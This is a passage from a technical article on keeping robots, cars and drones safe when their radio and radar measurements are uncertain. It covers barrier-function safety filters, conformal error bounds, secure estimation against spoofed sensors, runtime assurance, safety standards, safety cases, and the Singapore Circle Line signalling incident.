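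The software also relies on the car's estimate of its own position, which it uses to place every detected object on the map. Zhang and colleagues shifted this estimate by less than a metre in recorded data. Detection and tracking still worked, but the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate toward the car. A second radar wouldn't have helped, because the same error would have shifted the objects it detected.

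Building separate channels instead of combining all the sensors at the start can reduce shared failures. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) distinguishes sensors that only cover the same area from channels that can each support safe driving alone. If a car needs camera, radar and lidar together for an accurate picture, losing one may disable the system. With two complete channels, the car can continue on one if the other fails. Separate channels cost more, and they can still fail together if they share a map, clock or power supply.

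Engineers can find some of the sensors that fail together by introducing one disturbance at a time and recording which sensors change. In a factory, they could park a loaded metal trolley where it blocks the safety radar and check whether the system also loses the ultra-wideband tags behind the trolley. If the trolley blocks both, a second radar on the opposite wall would add more protection than another tag receiver beside the first radar.

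## Control methods for measurements of uncertain quality

A controller relies on measurements that contain some error, such as the measured distance to an obstacle. If engineers know how large the error can be, they can add a safety margin to cover it. Otherwise, they can estimate a limit from past errors, look for sensors that contradict the others, or switch to a simpler control program when something seems wrong. All four methods can come with a mathematical guarantee, but each guarantee depends on an assumption that radio measurements can violate.

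### Safety margins from a known error bound

A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.8 m to stop, assuming perfect measurements and brakes that respond instantly. Suppose the measured distance to an obstacle can be up to 1 m too long, the measured speed can be up to 0.5 m/s too low, and the brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the measurement. The car may then be travelling at 15.5 m/s, and the measured distance must be at least 25.7 m to guarantee that it stops in time.

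| Part of the distance | Perfect sensing, no delay | With errors and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Travel before the brakes take effect | 0 m | 4.7 m |
| Braking | 18.8 m | 20.0 m |
| Error in the measured distance | 0 m | 1.0 m |
| Total | 18.8 m | 25.7 m |

The delay accounts for two-thirds of the extra 6.9 m, so faster processing could help this car more than a more accurate radar.

A control barrier function turns such a margin into a rule that the controller applies at every moment. It is a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For a car with perfect sensing, h can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, d − v²/2a, where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the braking deceleration. The controller may take any action that satisfies

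rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that sets how quickly the machine may use up its margin. A large margin may shrink quickly, but a margin of zero may not shrink at all, so h never becomes negative. The function qualifies as a control barrier function only if some available action satisfies the rule in every safe state.

If γ is 1 per second, a car at 15 m/s may no longer accelerate once the obstacle is 33.8 m away. It must brake at 3 m/s² or more at 26.3 m, and at the full 6 m/s² at 18.8 m. Engineers often put this rule in a safety filter, a small program between the main controller and the motors or brakes. The main controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the closest action the rule permits.

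The filter needs the true state, which it doesn't have. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore added a penalty for measurement error:

estimated rate of change of h − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −γh

Here the filter calculates h from the estimated state, ε is the largest possible error in that estimate, and ‖u‖ is the size of the control action. L₁ and L₂ measure how strongly the terms of the rule depend on the state. If the error never exceeds ε and the controller always satisfies this stricter rule, the true state stays safe. The ‖u‖ term makes the rule stricter for stronger actions, because a mistaken action does more damage when it is strong.

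Dean and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated Segway. A model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the Segway's position and tilt, and the researchers assumed a maximum error ε of 0.2. The Segway tilted beyond the safe range with the ordinary filter but stayed within it with the measurement-robust filter. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed limit, so the safety proof didn't strictly apply.

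When the error exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer holds. If the measured distance in the braking example is 4 m too long instead of 1 m, and the other errors are at their limits, the car needs 3 m more than it has to stop and hits the obstacle at 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. A reliable bound is hard to find for radio measurements because reflections and blocked paths can cause very large errors. A bound that covered the worst of these would leave many machines unable to move.

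### Filters that tolerate larger errors

The measurement-robust rule can also become impossible to satisfy when the possible error is too large, even in states where an ordinary barrier function would work. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) points out this problem and proposes an alternative that engineers can build without knowing the error bound. This alternative keeps the machine in the original safe region when errors are small and in a somewhat larger region when they are moderate.

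Engineers still need the bound to calculate how much larger that region is, so the method mostly postpones the problem. The guarantee that a suitable filter always exists also assumes unlimited control power, but a car's brakes, for example, have a maximum force. The strength of the filter is also hard to choose. In one simulation, a robot with a strong filter stayed near the middle of a corridor and barely followed its planned path, although the actual error was small. A very strong filter can even reduce the error that the robot tolerates, because tiny changes in the measurement then cause sharp changes in its commands.

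Another approach is to require one action that is safe for every position the machine might be in. This can leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle. The robot should steer left if it is slightly to the left of the obstacle's centre, and right if it is slightly to the right. When it could be on either side, no single steering command suits both cases, so it slows down or stops.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) presents two filters meant to avoid this indecision. The first assumes the worst case for how the machine will move if left alone, but uses the best estimate of its position to decide which way to steer, so it can commit to one side. However, it must then check whether the chosen action is provably safe, and sometimes the check fails. The second filter uses a neural network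 that first imitates the worst-case calculation and then learns, from simulated runs, where it can use a smaller margin.

The researchers compared these filters with earlier ones on a simulated drone that had to fly around an obstacle. The table gives the results of 1,000 flights per filter at the higher of two error levels.

| Filter | Collisions | Safe but too slow to reach the goal | Computing time per step |
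|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed extra margin, weak | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed extra margin, strong | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| One action safe for every possible position | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case motion, best estimate for steering | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The fixed-margin filters are versions of Nanayakkara and colleagues' filter. The collisions that occurred with them show the danger of choosing a margin without knowing the error. The filter that considers every possible position was safe, but it took 45 milliseconds per step, so it could make only about 22 decisions a second.

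Rober and colleagues also tested the learned filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that estimated its position from its leg movements and motion sensors. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a 15 cm sideways error. The robot collided with an obstacle in three of ten trials with the ordinary filter and in none with the learned filter.

This is useful evidence from a real machine, but ten trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The researchers had also measured the drift beforehand and chosen the sideways error themselves, so they could set a bound that covered both. A robot that relies on radio ranges in an unfamiliar building wouldn't have that advantage. The learned filter has no formal guarantee either, since the network may set too small a margin in situations unlike those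 in its training data.

### Error bounds learned from data

Nobody may know the largest possible error, but engineers can usually measure a sample of errors. Conformal prediction turns such a sample into a bound without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other shape. Suppose engineers drive past objects at surveyed positions, record 999 errors in the measured distance and accept a 1% risk that the next error exceeds the bound. They sort the errors by size and take the one with rank

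k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where N is the number of errors and α the accepted risk. Here k = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the bound is the 990th smallest error.

If the next error comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are above the 990th-ranked recorded error, so the next error has a 1% chance of exceeding it. This assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they occurred carries no information.

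If the 990th error is 1 m, engineers can use 1 m in the braking calculation, but the car will then have enough room for the distance error in 99% of cases instead of all of them. A 1% risk is far too high for many braking systems. To reduce it to one in ten million, the risk used earlier to illustrate protection levels, engineers would need at least 9,999,999 recorded errors.

As with protection levels, the risk has to be defined over a period. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) does this by recording only the largest error in each complete run. The bound then covers a whole manoeuvre, but it is usually wider, and each run supplies only one calibration value.

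#### An average that can hide the dangerous places

The guarantee holds on average over cases like those in the calibration set. Suppose 90% of the calibration drives were on open roads and 10% were between tall buildings. If the error exceeds the bound in 0.1% of cases on open roads and 9.1% between buildings, the average is still 1%. A delivery robot that operates only between buildings would exceed its bound about nine times as often as the guaranteed average. Engineers can calibrate each environment separately, but the machine must then recognise which environment it is in.

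The average also covers all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. For any one set of 999 errors, the true risk would typically be between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

A change in conditions can do much more harm. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 paper, applies a known theorem to show that the possible loss of coverage grows with the distance between the old and new error distributions. For example, if 5% of a robot's work moves to a new hall with metal racks, the risk could rise from 1% to about 6%. A change that does not affect the errors, such as starting the robot further from the obstacles, does little harm.

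Several methods widen the bound to allow for such changes, but engineers have to specify how large a change to expect. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the difficulty of measuring that change as the main obstacle to using these methods in practice. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) reports case studies in which both ordinary conformal prediction and a robust version designed for changed conditions missed the 90% target in nearly all settings. Even data that resembled the training conditions differed from the calibration data by more than the robust version allowed.

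*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman and Deshmukh, 2026) uses a generative model to produce data for the new environment, then widens the bound to allow for the model's errors. The planner stayed safe under several kinds of change in a simulator. The method is promising for changes that engineers can describe, such as a denser crowd, but it helps less with those they didn't think to include, such as an unexpected reflection.

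#### When the controller changes what it measures

A controller can invalidate its own calibration. Suppose a warehouse robot records its measurement errors while keeping well away from the shelves. The resulting error bound is small, so the planner lets the robot drive closer to the shelves, where reflections are stronger, errors are larger, and the bound no longer holds.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues studied the same circular dependence with a simulated car and a pedestrian who reacts to it. The bound was meant to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs. When the software calibrated only once, the share fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after each change of plan worked eventually, but the share was also close to zero in the early rounds. In these failures, the pedestrian left the region that the planner had treated as sufficiently certain to contain them, but the car did not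 necessarily hit them.

The researchers' remedy adds an allowance for the next change of plan:

new bound = measured bound + β × (size of the change in the car's plan)

The constant β limits how much a change in the car's actions can alter the pedestrian's path. The bound and the plan depend on each other, so the software changes both gradually. In a second simulation, with six drones, one drone began with a very cautious bound of 8 m. The first calibration gave 1.31 m, but the method reduced the bound only to 3.82 m, because a sudden drop would have changed the drone's behaviour too much. After five rounds the bound was about 1 m. The method met the 90% target in both simulations.

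The drone comparison was less demanding than it looks because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way, so all four methods avoided every collision, including those without a valid guarantee. The remedy also needs a safe starting bound and a reliable value of β. Engineers can estimate β from data, but a pedestrian who suddenly runs would exceed that estimate.

A later paper, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), combines the same idea with control barrier functions, so the safety rule uses the learned bound directly. This would suit a machine whose measurement errors depend on where it moves. None of these methods gives a probability that holds against an attacker, who can wait for the rare case or create one that was never in the calibration set.

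### Recovering the state when some sensors are false

Secure state estimation assumes that only a limited number of sensors give false readings, but allows those readings to be wrong by any amount. With three position sensors, for example, the software can accept the position that two of them agree on, even if the third is wrong by a kilometre.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, a paper published in a journal in 2014, worked out when this is possible for machines that move according to known linear equations:

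x′ = Ax and y = Cx + e

Here x is the current state, x′ is the next state, and y is the list of sensor readings. A describes the motion, C describes what each sensor measures, and e contains the false part of each reading, which can be any size. The known effect of the control commands can be subtracted first without changing the result.

The software can correct q false sensors if every possible difference between two states would show up, at some point, in the readings of more than 2q sensors. If two different states can each explain the data when q sensors are assumed false, then at most 2q sensors can distinguish those states. When more than 2q sensors can distinguish them, at least one accurate sensor contradicts the wrong state. The false sensors must therefore be fewer than half of the total. A system with three or four sensors can tolerate at most one false sensor, and a system with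 five or six can tolerate at most two.

A system may be unable to correct a false sensor, even with several sensors, if they measure different things. For example, a car may have a satellite position, a lidar position and a wheel-speed sensor. If the satellite position is wrong by a constant 20 m, the lidar position will disagree with it, but the wheel sensor gives the same speed whichever position is right. Only two sensors can therefore distinguish the two positions, and correcting one false sensor requires more than two. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate false readings from just under half of their sensors, which is the maximum possible, but this common arrangement is one of the exceptions.

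The proof has several other conditions:

- **Known motion.** The equations must describe the machine accurately. Skidding or a gust of wind can look like a false sensor.
- **A fixed set of false sensors.** The attacker can't switch from one sensor to another during the period that the software examines. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic when taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state.
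- **Exact honest sensors.** The original theory has no measurement noise, although radio measurements always have some.
- **Enough computing power.** Checking how many false sensors a system can tolerate may require testing every combination. With 10 sensors there are 1,024 combinations, and with 30 there are more than a billion.

Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data is very slow in general. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster calculation that minimises the total size of the unexplained errors instead of the number of sensors with errors. The faster calculation works only under a stricter condition, so it may correct fewer false sensors than the slow method.

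For wireless sensing, the weakest assumption is that only a limited number of sensors are false. Three satellite receivers on one drone count as three sensors in the equations, but one spoofer can give all three the same false position. The method would then accept the false majority and could reject a correct lidar position. As with other shared causes of failure, engineers have to count sources that can fail separately rather than devices.

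#### Acting safely without knowing which sensor is right

A machine doesn't always need to identify a false sensor to act safely. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) built a drone controller that lists every state the drone could be in if one sensor were false, allowing for limited noise in the others. It then uses a barrier function to select a command that is safe for all of those states. The drone had two readings each for its position and speed along two horizontal directions, eight in total. When two position readings disagree, they can't show which one is wrong, but the method still works if one of them is right.

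The researchers flew the drone in a 6 m by 6 m area and falsified one position reading in four ways. With an ordinary safety filter that accepted the false reading, the drone left the permitted area in three of the four tests, staying inside only when the falsification was random noise. After the researchers switched on the secure filter, the drone returned to the area and stayed there in every test.

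The protection reduced the space the drone could use. In one test, the false reading placed the drone 1.5 m from its true position. A filter that must keep both positions inside the 6 m wide area has to give up about 1.5 m on one side, or a quarter of the width, and the drone's path did become more cautious on that side. If the two positions had been more than 6 m apart, they could not both have been inside the area.

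These flights provide stronger evidence than a simulation, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers altered the data in software rather than transmitting false signals. The second set of readings was an exact copy of the first until they altered it, so the two sets had no independent errors. Satellite corrections made the positions accurate to about 2 cm, and the flight controller that carried out the commands kept its own unaltered estimate. A real spoofer could have affected both receivers and the flight controller.

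The proof also assumes that a safe command always exists. When the software found none, the drone received a command to stop moving. Stopping works in a test area on a calm day, but a drone needs a correct speed measurement to hold still.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can prove much more about a short program that applies the brakes than about a neural network that drives through a city. Runtime assurance relies on this difference. Simplex, the best-known design, combines a capable controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller with proven behaviour, and a monitor that selects which one operates the system. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running.

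In the braking example, a learned driver could control the car until the measured distance to an obstacle fell to 25.7 m, when the monitor would give control to a program that only brakes. Before then, the learned driver could make any mistake without causing this particular collision. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how the learned driver works, which makes runtime assurance attractive for AI agents. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of runtime assurance as limiting the learned controller's authority to times when the safety assumptions hold.

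The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Engineers calculate a region of states from which recovery is certain, and the learned controller may act only inside it. If they assume a wet road, where the car brakes at only 3 m/s², the stopping distance from 15 m/s is 37.5 m before any allowance for errors. On a dry road, the monitor would then take control from the learned controller twice as early as necessary.

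Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by adjusting the safe region to current conditions and choosing among several simple controllers. Their system kept a mobile robot safe when they introduced faults, and also protected it from a controller trained by imitation. Adjusting the region makes the robot's behavior less conservative, but it adds another measurement that can be wrong. If the software mistakes a wet floor for a dry one, it will switch controllers too late.

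The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a monitor that switches back once the machine is safe and stable. If the limits for taking and returning control are the same, a measurement that fluctuates by half a metre can make the controllers alternate several times a second. A car that starts braking when an obstacle is 25.7 m away might therefore return control only when the obstacle is at least 30 m away and several measurements agree.

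#### When the monitor trusts the same measurement

A verified controller can still act on a wrong distance measurement. Suppose the radar puts an obstacle at 50 m when it is 20 m away. The learned driver continues, the monitor does not intervene because 50 m counts as safe, and the braking program never starts. The software behaves exactly as proved, but the proof assumes that the measured distance is correct.

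The same problem can make the reserve controller dangerous after it takes over. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, for example, a verified controller that used only the faulty left altimeter could have cut the thrust just as the autothrottle did.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains why duplicating the same software or sensor gives little protection against such errors, and recommends backup systems that use different methods or kinds of sensor. A factory robot with a separate safety radar follows this principle. The approach works well for the robot because stopping requires almost no information, but a drone's backup controller needs to know which way is up, how fast the drone is moving and preferably where it can land.

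Disagreement between sensors can also trigger the switch, without the monitor having to determine which sensor is right. But if the satellite receiver and the lidar disagree, the reserve controller needs measurements that depend on neither, such as wheel speed and a camera view of the lane. Otherwise, it will act on the same doubtful position that the learned controller was using. Lost measurements cause the same problem.

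### The cost of caution

All four methods keep the machine further from danger than perfect sensing would require, so its tasks take longer. In the braking example, a car with only 18.8 m of clear road ahead can travel at 15 m/s with perfect measurements but at only 12.4 m/s with the assumed errors and delay. A journey at the lower speed takes about 21% longer.

The loss is similar when many vehicles share a route. If automated vehicles 5 m long travel at 15 m/s and keep a gap equal to their full stopping distance, one lane can carry about 2,270 vehicles an hour with perfect sensing and 1,760 with the larger margin. Human drivers usually leave a much smaller gap because they expect the car ahead to brake gradually instead of stopping on the spot. An automated car can make the same assumption, but it then also needs a bound on how hard the car ahead can brake.

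Indoor robots can lose even more speed. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Goal-oriented Semantic Sensing, Communication, and Control for Robotics*, summarise the limits in ISO 3691-4, a standard for driverless industrial trucks. A truck with an obstacle within half a metre of its side may travel at up to 1.2 m/s. The limit falls to 0.7 m/s if the clearance in front is also less than half a metre, and to 0.3 m/s if the truck can't detect people. A truck that treated doubtful measurements as a failure to detect people would take 200 seconds to travel a 60 m aisle, instead of 50.

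Safety and performance don't always conflict, though. In a case study by Wu and colleagues, a drone followed a moving target using commands sent over a wireless link. Choosing which received commands to carry out by their importance to the task more than doubled the share of safe operation and raised the tracking success rate more than 4.5 times, because old or irrelevant commands had been reducing both. Reducing the delay in the braking example would also make the car both faster and safer.

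Stopping suddenly can create hazards besides rear-end collisions. A forklift may drop its load, and a drone that hovers while it waits for a reliable position drains its battery. An attacker can also exploit a controller that stops when its measurements are uncertain, since making a position uncertain is easier than faking a precise one. Jamming that stops every delivery robot in a street may block an ambulance, even if none of the robots receives a false position.

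Slowing down as uncertainty grows avoids many sudden stops. Suppose the possible distance error in the braking example rises from 1 m to 4 m while the car has 25.7 m of clear road. A car that treats 1 m as a fixed limit must brake fully or hand over control. A car that recalculates its speed needs to slow only from 15 to 13.9 m/s, which takes about a second of gentle braking. But the car must start braking before the margin runs out, so the sensor has to report the larger uncertainty early enough. If a radar or satellite receiver reports low uncertainty for a false measurement, this method will not slow the car.

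## Standards, tests and safety arguments for the whole loop

A proof about a controller holds only under its assumptions. Before a machine goes into service, someone must also show that those assumptions hold for the actual receiver, software, brakes and building. Engineers call this work assurance. Standards divide it by the cause of the danger, and any of these causes can make a radio sensor give wrong readings.

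### One error, four causes

If a driverless warehouse vehicle calculates its position from ultra-wideband ranges and gets it wrong by 4 m, the standard that applies depends on what caused the error.

| Cause of the error | Standard for cars | Standard for factories |
|---|---|---|
| A clock in the receiver is faulty | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
| A steel rack blocks the direct path, and the receiver works as designed | ISO 21448 | Standards for particular devices, such as IEC's radar specification |
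| Someone transmits a false signal | ISO/SAE 21434 | IEC 62443 |
| A neural network mistakes a reflection for the direct signal | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/IEC TR 5469, with a successor in preparation |

ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508, the standard that defines SILs. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the driving situation occurs and whether people could still control the outcome. The combined rating determines how strict the development process must be. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the standard requires evidence for individual software components as well as the whole car.

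A radar can pass all of this and still mistake a guardrail for an obstacle, as Honda's did. ISO 21448 covers such cases, in which the equipment works but its performance or specification isn't good enough. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, could leave out ISO 21448 because the system had no complex sensors, but a safety argument for a car that brakes on radar data has to include it.

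The security standard ISO/SAE 21434 covers threat analysis, security goals and verification over a vehicle's whole life, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026). IEC 62443, the security standard for industrial control systems, grades protection by the skill and resources of the attacker it should withstand. Neither produces a failure rate that engineers could add to the one from IEC 61508.

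### Where a radio sensor falls between the standards

ISO 21448, published in Sweden as *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten* (SIS, 2022), excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. It therefore applies when an oncoming car's radar happens to hide a pedestrian's echo, but ISO/SAE 21434 applies when someone transmits the same signal on purpose, even though the affected radar's output is identical. As a result, one team might test ordinary interference and another might test access to the car's computer network, while neither tests a strong, deliberate signal that enters through the antenna.

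*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the separation between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers have to keep two sets of terms and documents consistent, and the paper found no way to validate the safety concepts of ISO 26262 when the sensor is noisy. A disconnected sensor either triggers the safe reaction or doesn't, but a noisy distance measurement might trigger it in 998 of 1,000 runs, and someone then has to decide whether that is enough.

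The paper also finds that ISO 21448 is vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a target for each component. This is a serious gap for radar, because the number of pedestrians a radar can be allowed to miss depends on what the camera detects, how fast the car travels and how well it brakes.

ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification for automated driving, is meant to bring the separate standards together. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes it as extending ISO 26262 to cars in which the driver is no longer the fallback.

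### Standards for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use in a safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Work on the full standard, ISO 8800, was still at an early stage in October 2026.

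The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) supports the view that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 don't sufficiently address AI. It also finds that car standards give data far less explicit attention than general AI standards do. This matters for radar because a network trained on echoes from one device may fail on another.

In industry, the main change is the third edition of IEC 61508, which will replace the edition of 2010. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sorts AI software into three classes:

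- Class I is software that engineers can assess with existing safety methods, and the standard applies to it.
- Class II needs additional methods, which a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply.
- Class III is software for which no sufficient set of methods is known. The draft allows a SIL for the hardware that runs it, but doesn't extend the standard to the software itself.

A deep network that processes raw radar echoes is unlikely to fit class I. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety standards, explains that such systems are too complex to describe in full. The third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a companion document with examples of use, was still listed as a committee draft in April 2026.

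For now, the most practical option is to put a conventional safety function around the AI, one of three arrangements covered by ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). A safety radar beside a robot and runtime assurance both work this way, but each still depends on its own measurements being right.

### A safety case for a warehouse vehicle

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can connect the separate standards because it traces harm back to its causes.

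Suppose a driverless vehicle carries pallets through a warehouse at 2 m/s and must stop before a pedestrian crossing. It uses its ultra-wideband position to calculate how far away the crossing is. The top claim of the safety argument might be that, in this warehouse, a wrong position causes the vehicle to hit a person less than once in ten million hours. Four subclaims support this claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Distance to allow |
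|---|---|---|
| Error bound: any position that the software accepts is wrong by at most 0.5 m | Comparison with surveyed points across the warehouse, with racks full and empty | 0.5 m |
| Detection time: the software detects a lost or inconsistent position within 0.3 seconds | Tests with deliberately altered position data | 0.6 m |
| Fallback: the brakes act within 0.2 seconds and slow the vehicle by at least 1 m/s² | Braking tests with the heaviest load on a wet floor, and failure rates of the brake parts | 2.4 m |
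| Attack: an attacker can't make the software accept a position outside the bound | Threat analysis, secure ranging and attempts by outside testers | No extra distance if the claim holds |

The distances add up to 3.5 m, so the vehicle must begin stopping when the measured distance to the crossing is 3.5 m. If the position measurement fails just before that point, the vehicle still stops at the edge of the crossing.

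The error bound is the weakest part of the safety argument. Detection works when a position jumps or disappears, but it can miss a constant error, such as when a new steel rack makes every reading of a distance too long by the same amount. In the ultra-wideband tests described earlier, some steady readings were wrong, and errors on blocked paths often reached several metres. If the software places the vehicle 4 m further from the crossing than it is, the vehicle enters the crossing at full speed. The evidence for the bound also goes out of date whenever someone moves a rack.

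The attack subclaim has a different weakness. If outside testers try for a month to falsify the vehicle's position and fail, that shows the task was hard for them, but it doesn't give the probability of a successful attack. The safety case should therefore describe the attacker it assumes, such as someone with a transmitter outside the building but no access to the vehicle or the network, so that readers can see it doesn't cover a dishonest employee.

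Because the error bound is doubtful, the vehicle needs a second layer, such as a laser scanner that stops it when a person is ahead. Suppose the error in the accepted position exceeds its bound at most once in 1,000 hours, and the scanner fails to prevent a collision in at most one in 10,000 of those cases. Together, these rates allow at most one collision in ten million hours, which meets the top claim.

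### Why testing alone falls short

If dangerous failures occur at random with a rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million hours, the test must be long enough that a vehicle with exactly that rate would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time:

t = −ln(0.05)/λ = 3.0 × 10,000,000 = 30 million hours

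One vehicle running day and night would need about 3,400 years to complete the test. A hundred vehicles, each working 4,000 hours a year, would need 75 years. A single failure during the test would raise the required total to about 47 million hours.

The calculation also assumes that nothing changes. After a software update or a new warehouse layout, the earlier hours count only if engineers can show that the change doesn't affect safety.

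The test looks far easier with two layers. Showing that the position error exceeds its bound less than once in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours in which it never does. The hundred vehicles would complete those hours in about three days if each carried a reference instrument. Showing that the scanner fails in fewer than one case in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 83 hours at one trial every ten seconds.

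The saving depends on the two layers failing independently. A stack of metal crates could block the radio path and also hide a person from the scanner. If the scanner fails in 1% of the cases in which the position is wrong, both layers fail together once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times the target rate. To show by observation alone that the system meets the target, engineers would have to watch the scanner during 30,000 real position errors, which at one error in 1,000 hours would again take 30 million hours.

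### What other tests can add

Simulation can concentrate on rare situations. If a forklift parks in front of a radio anchor as someone steps onto the crossing, software can replay that minute thousands of times overnight with different speeds and loads. This shows the consequences of an error but not how often it occurs. Simulated measurements can also be far better than real ones, as the comparison of the simulated drone loop with the Shanghai field trial showed.

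Fault injection means deliberately putting a wrong value into the system and recording how it reacts. For the warehouse vehicle, engineers could offset the position by 0.2 to 4 m, freeze it or let it drift slowly. If the software detects all 300 injected errors in time, it probably misses fewer than 1% of errors of those kinds. Physical faults, like the parked trolley described earlier, can also reveal shared failures. Both kinds of test cover only causes that someone has thought of.

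The walls of a radio chamber absorb radio waves, so engineers can expose a receiver to interference of a known strength and repeat the test exactly. Such tests suit numerical limits like those in the FAA's altimeter rule. However, the walls also remove reflections, which are the warehouse vehicle's main problem, so engineers can learn little from a chamber test about the vehicle's error bound.

Field monitoring can reveal changes after the vehicles enter service. At one excessive position error per 1,000 hours, the hundred vehicles would have about 400 a year, enough to show whether the rate rises after a new rack arrives. US rules already require companies to report certain crashes of automated cars, but crashes are too rare to show such a change, and disagreements between sensors give an earlier warning. Logs of these disagreements will still miss any error that affects all the sensors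 in the same way.

### Criticism of safety cases

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who compiled the safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

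Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made the more general criticism that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. She recommends that they instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. Manufacturers also usually write their own safety cases, and regulators may lack the staff to check hundreds of pages of argument.

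Supporters reply that the argument should include the doubts. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* builds on Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in which engineers record reasons why each claim might be false. They must then answer each reason or openly accept the remaining risk. For the warehouse vehicle, one reason is that someone moves a rack after the survey. Engineers might answer it with a rule that vehicles travel at walking pace until technicians have repeated the survey.

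The reply answers much of Leveson's criticism, but it works only if someone thinks of the right doubt and has the authority to delay the project. An independent reviewer helps with both. Following a list of fixed requirements would not avoid the problem, because nobody has yet written one for many uses of radio positioning. A safety case at least lets a critical reader see the gap.

### Safe stops on Singapore's Circle Line

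A fallback that works every time can still make a service unreliable. On Singapore's driverless Circle Line metro, trains exchange signalling messages with trackside equipment by radio, and a train that loses the connection applies its emergency brakes. The link carries messages rather than distance measurements, but a machine that loses a measurement needs the same kind of fallback.

The Land Transport Authority said that trains on the line lost the connection about 200 times between 28 August and 2 September 2016 (Coconuts, *A train with faulty signalling hardware*). Trains ran more slowly and less often. Interference Technology's *Mystery Signal Disrupts Singapore Train* reports that the authority and the operator suspended mobile phone signals at four stations to look for the source.

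The trouble returned in early November. *Rogue Train along the Circle Line MRT* (2016), from the government technology agency GovTech, describes how data scientists plotted the incidents by time and place. Some of the incidents fell along a straight line, suggesting that the cause was moving along the track. The cause was a train, PV46, whose faulty hardware sent out stray signals that cut off communication with trains behind it and trains travelling in the opposite direction. The trains that braked had nothing wrong with them, so inspecting them wouldn't have revealed the cause.

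A SIL limits only dangerous failures, so none of these stops would count against it, and a system could meet it however often it stopped the train. But repeated emergency braking can injure standing passengers.

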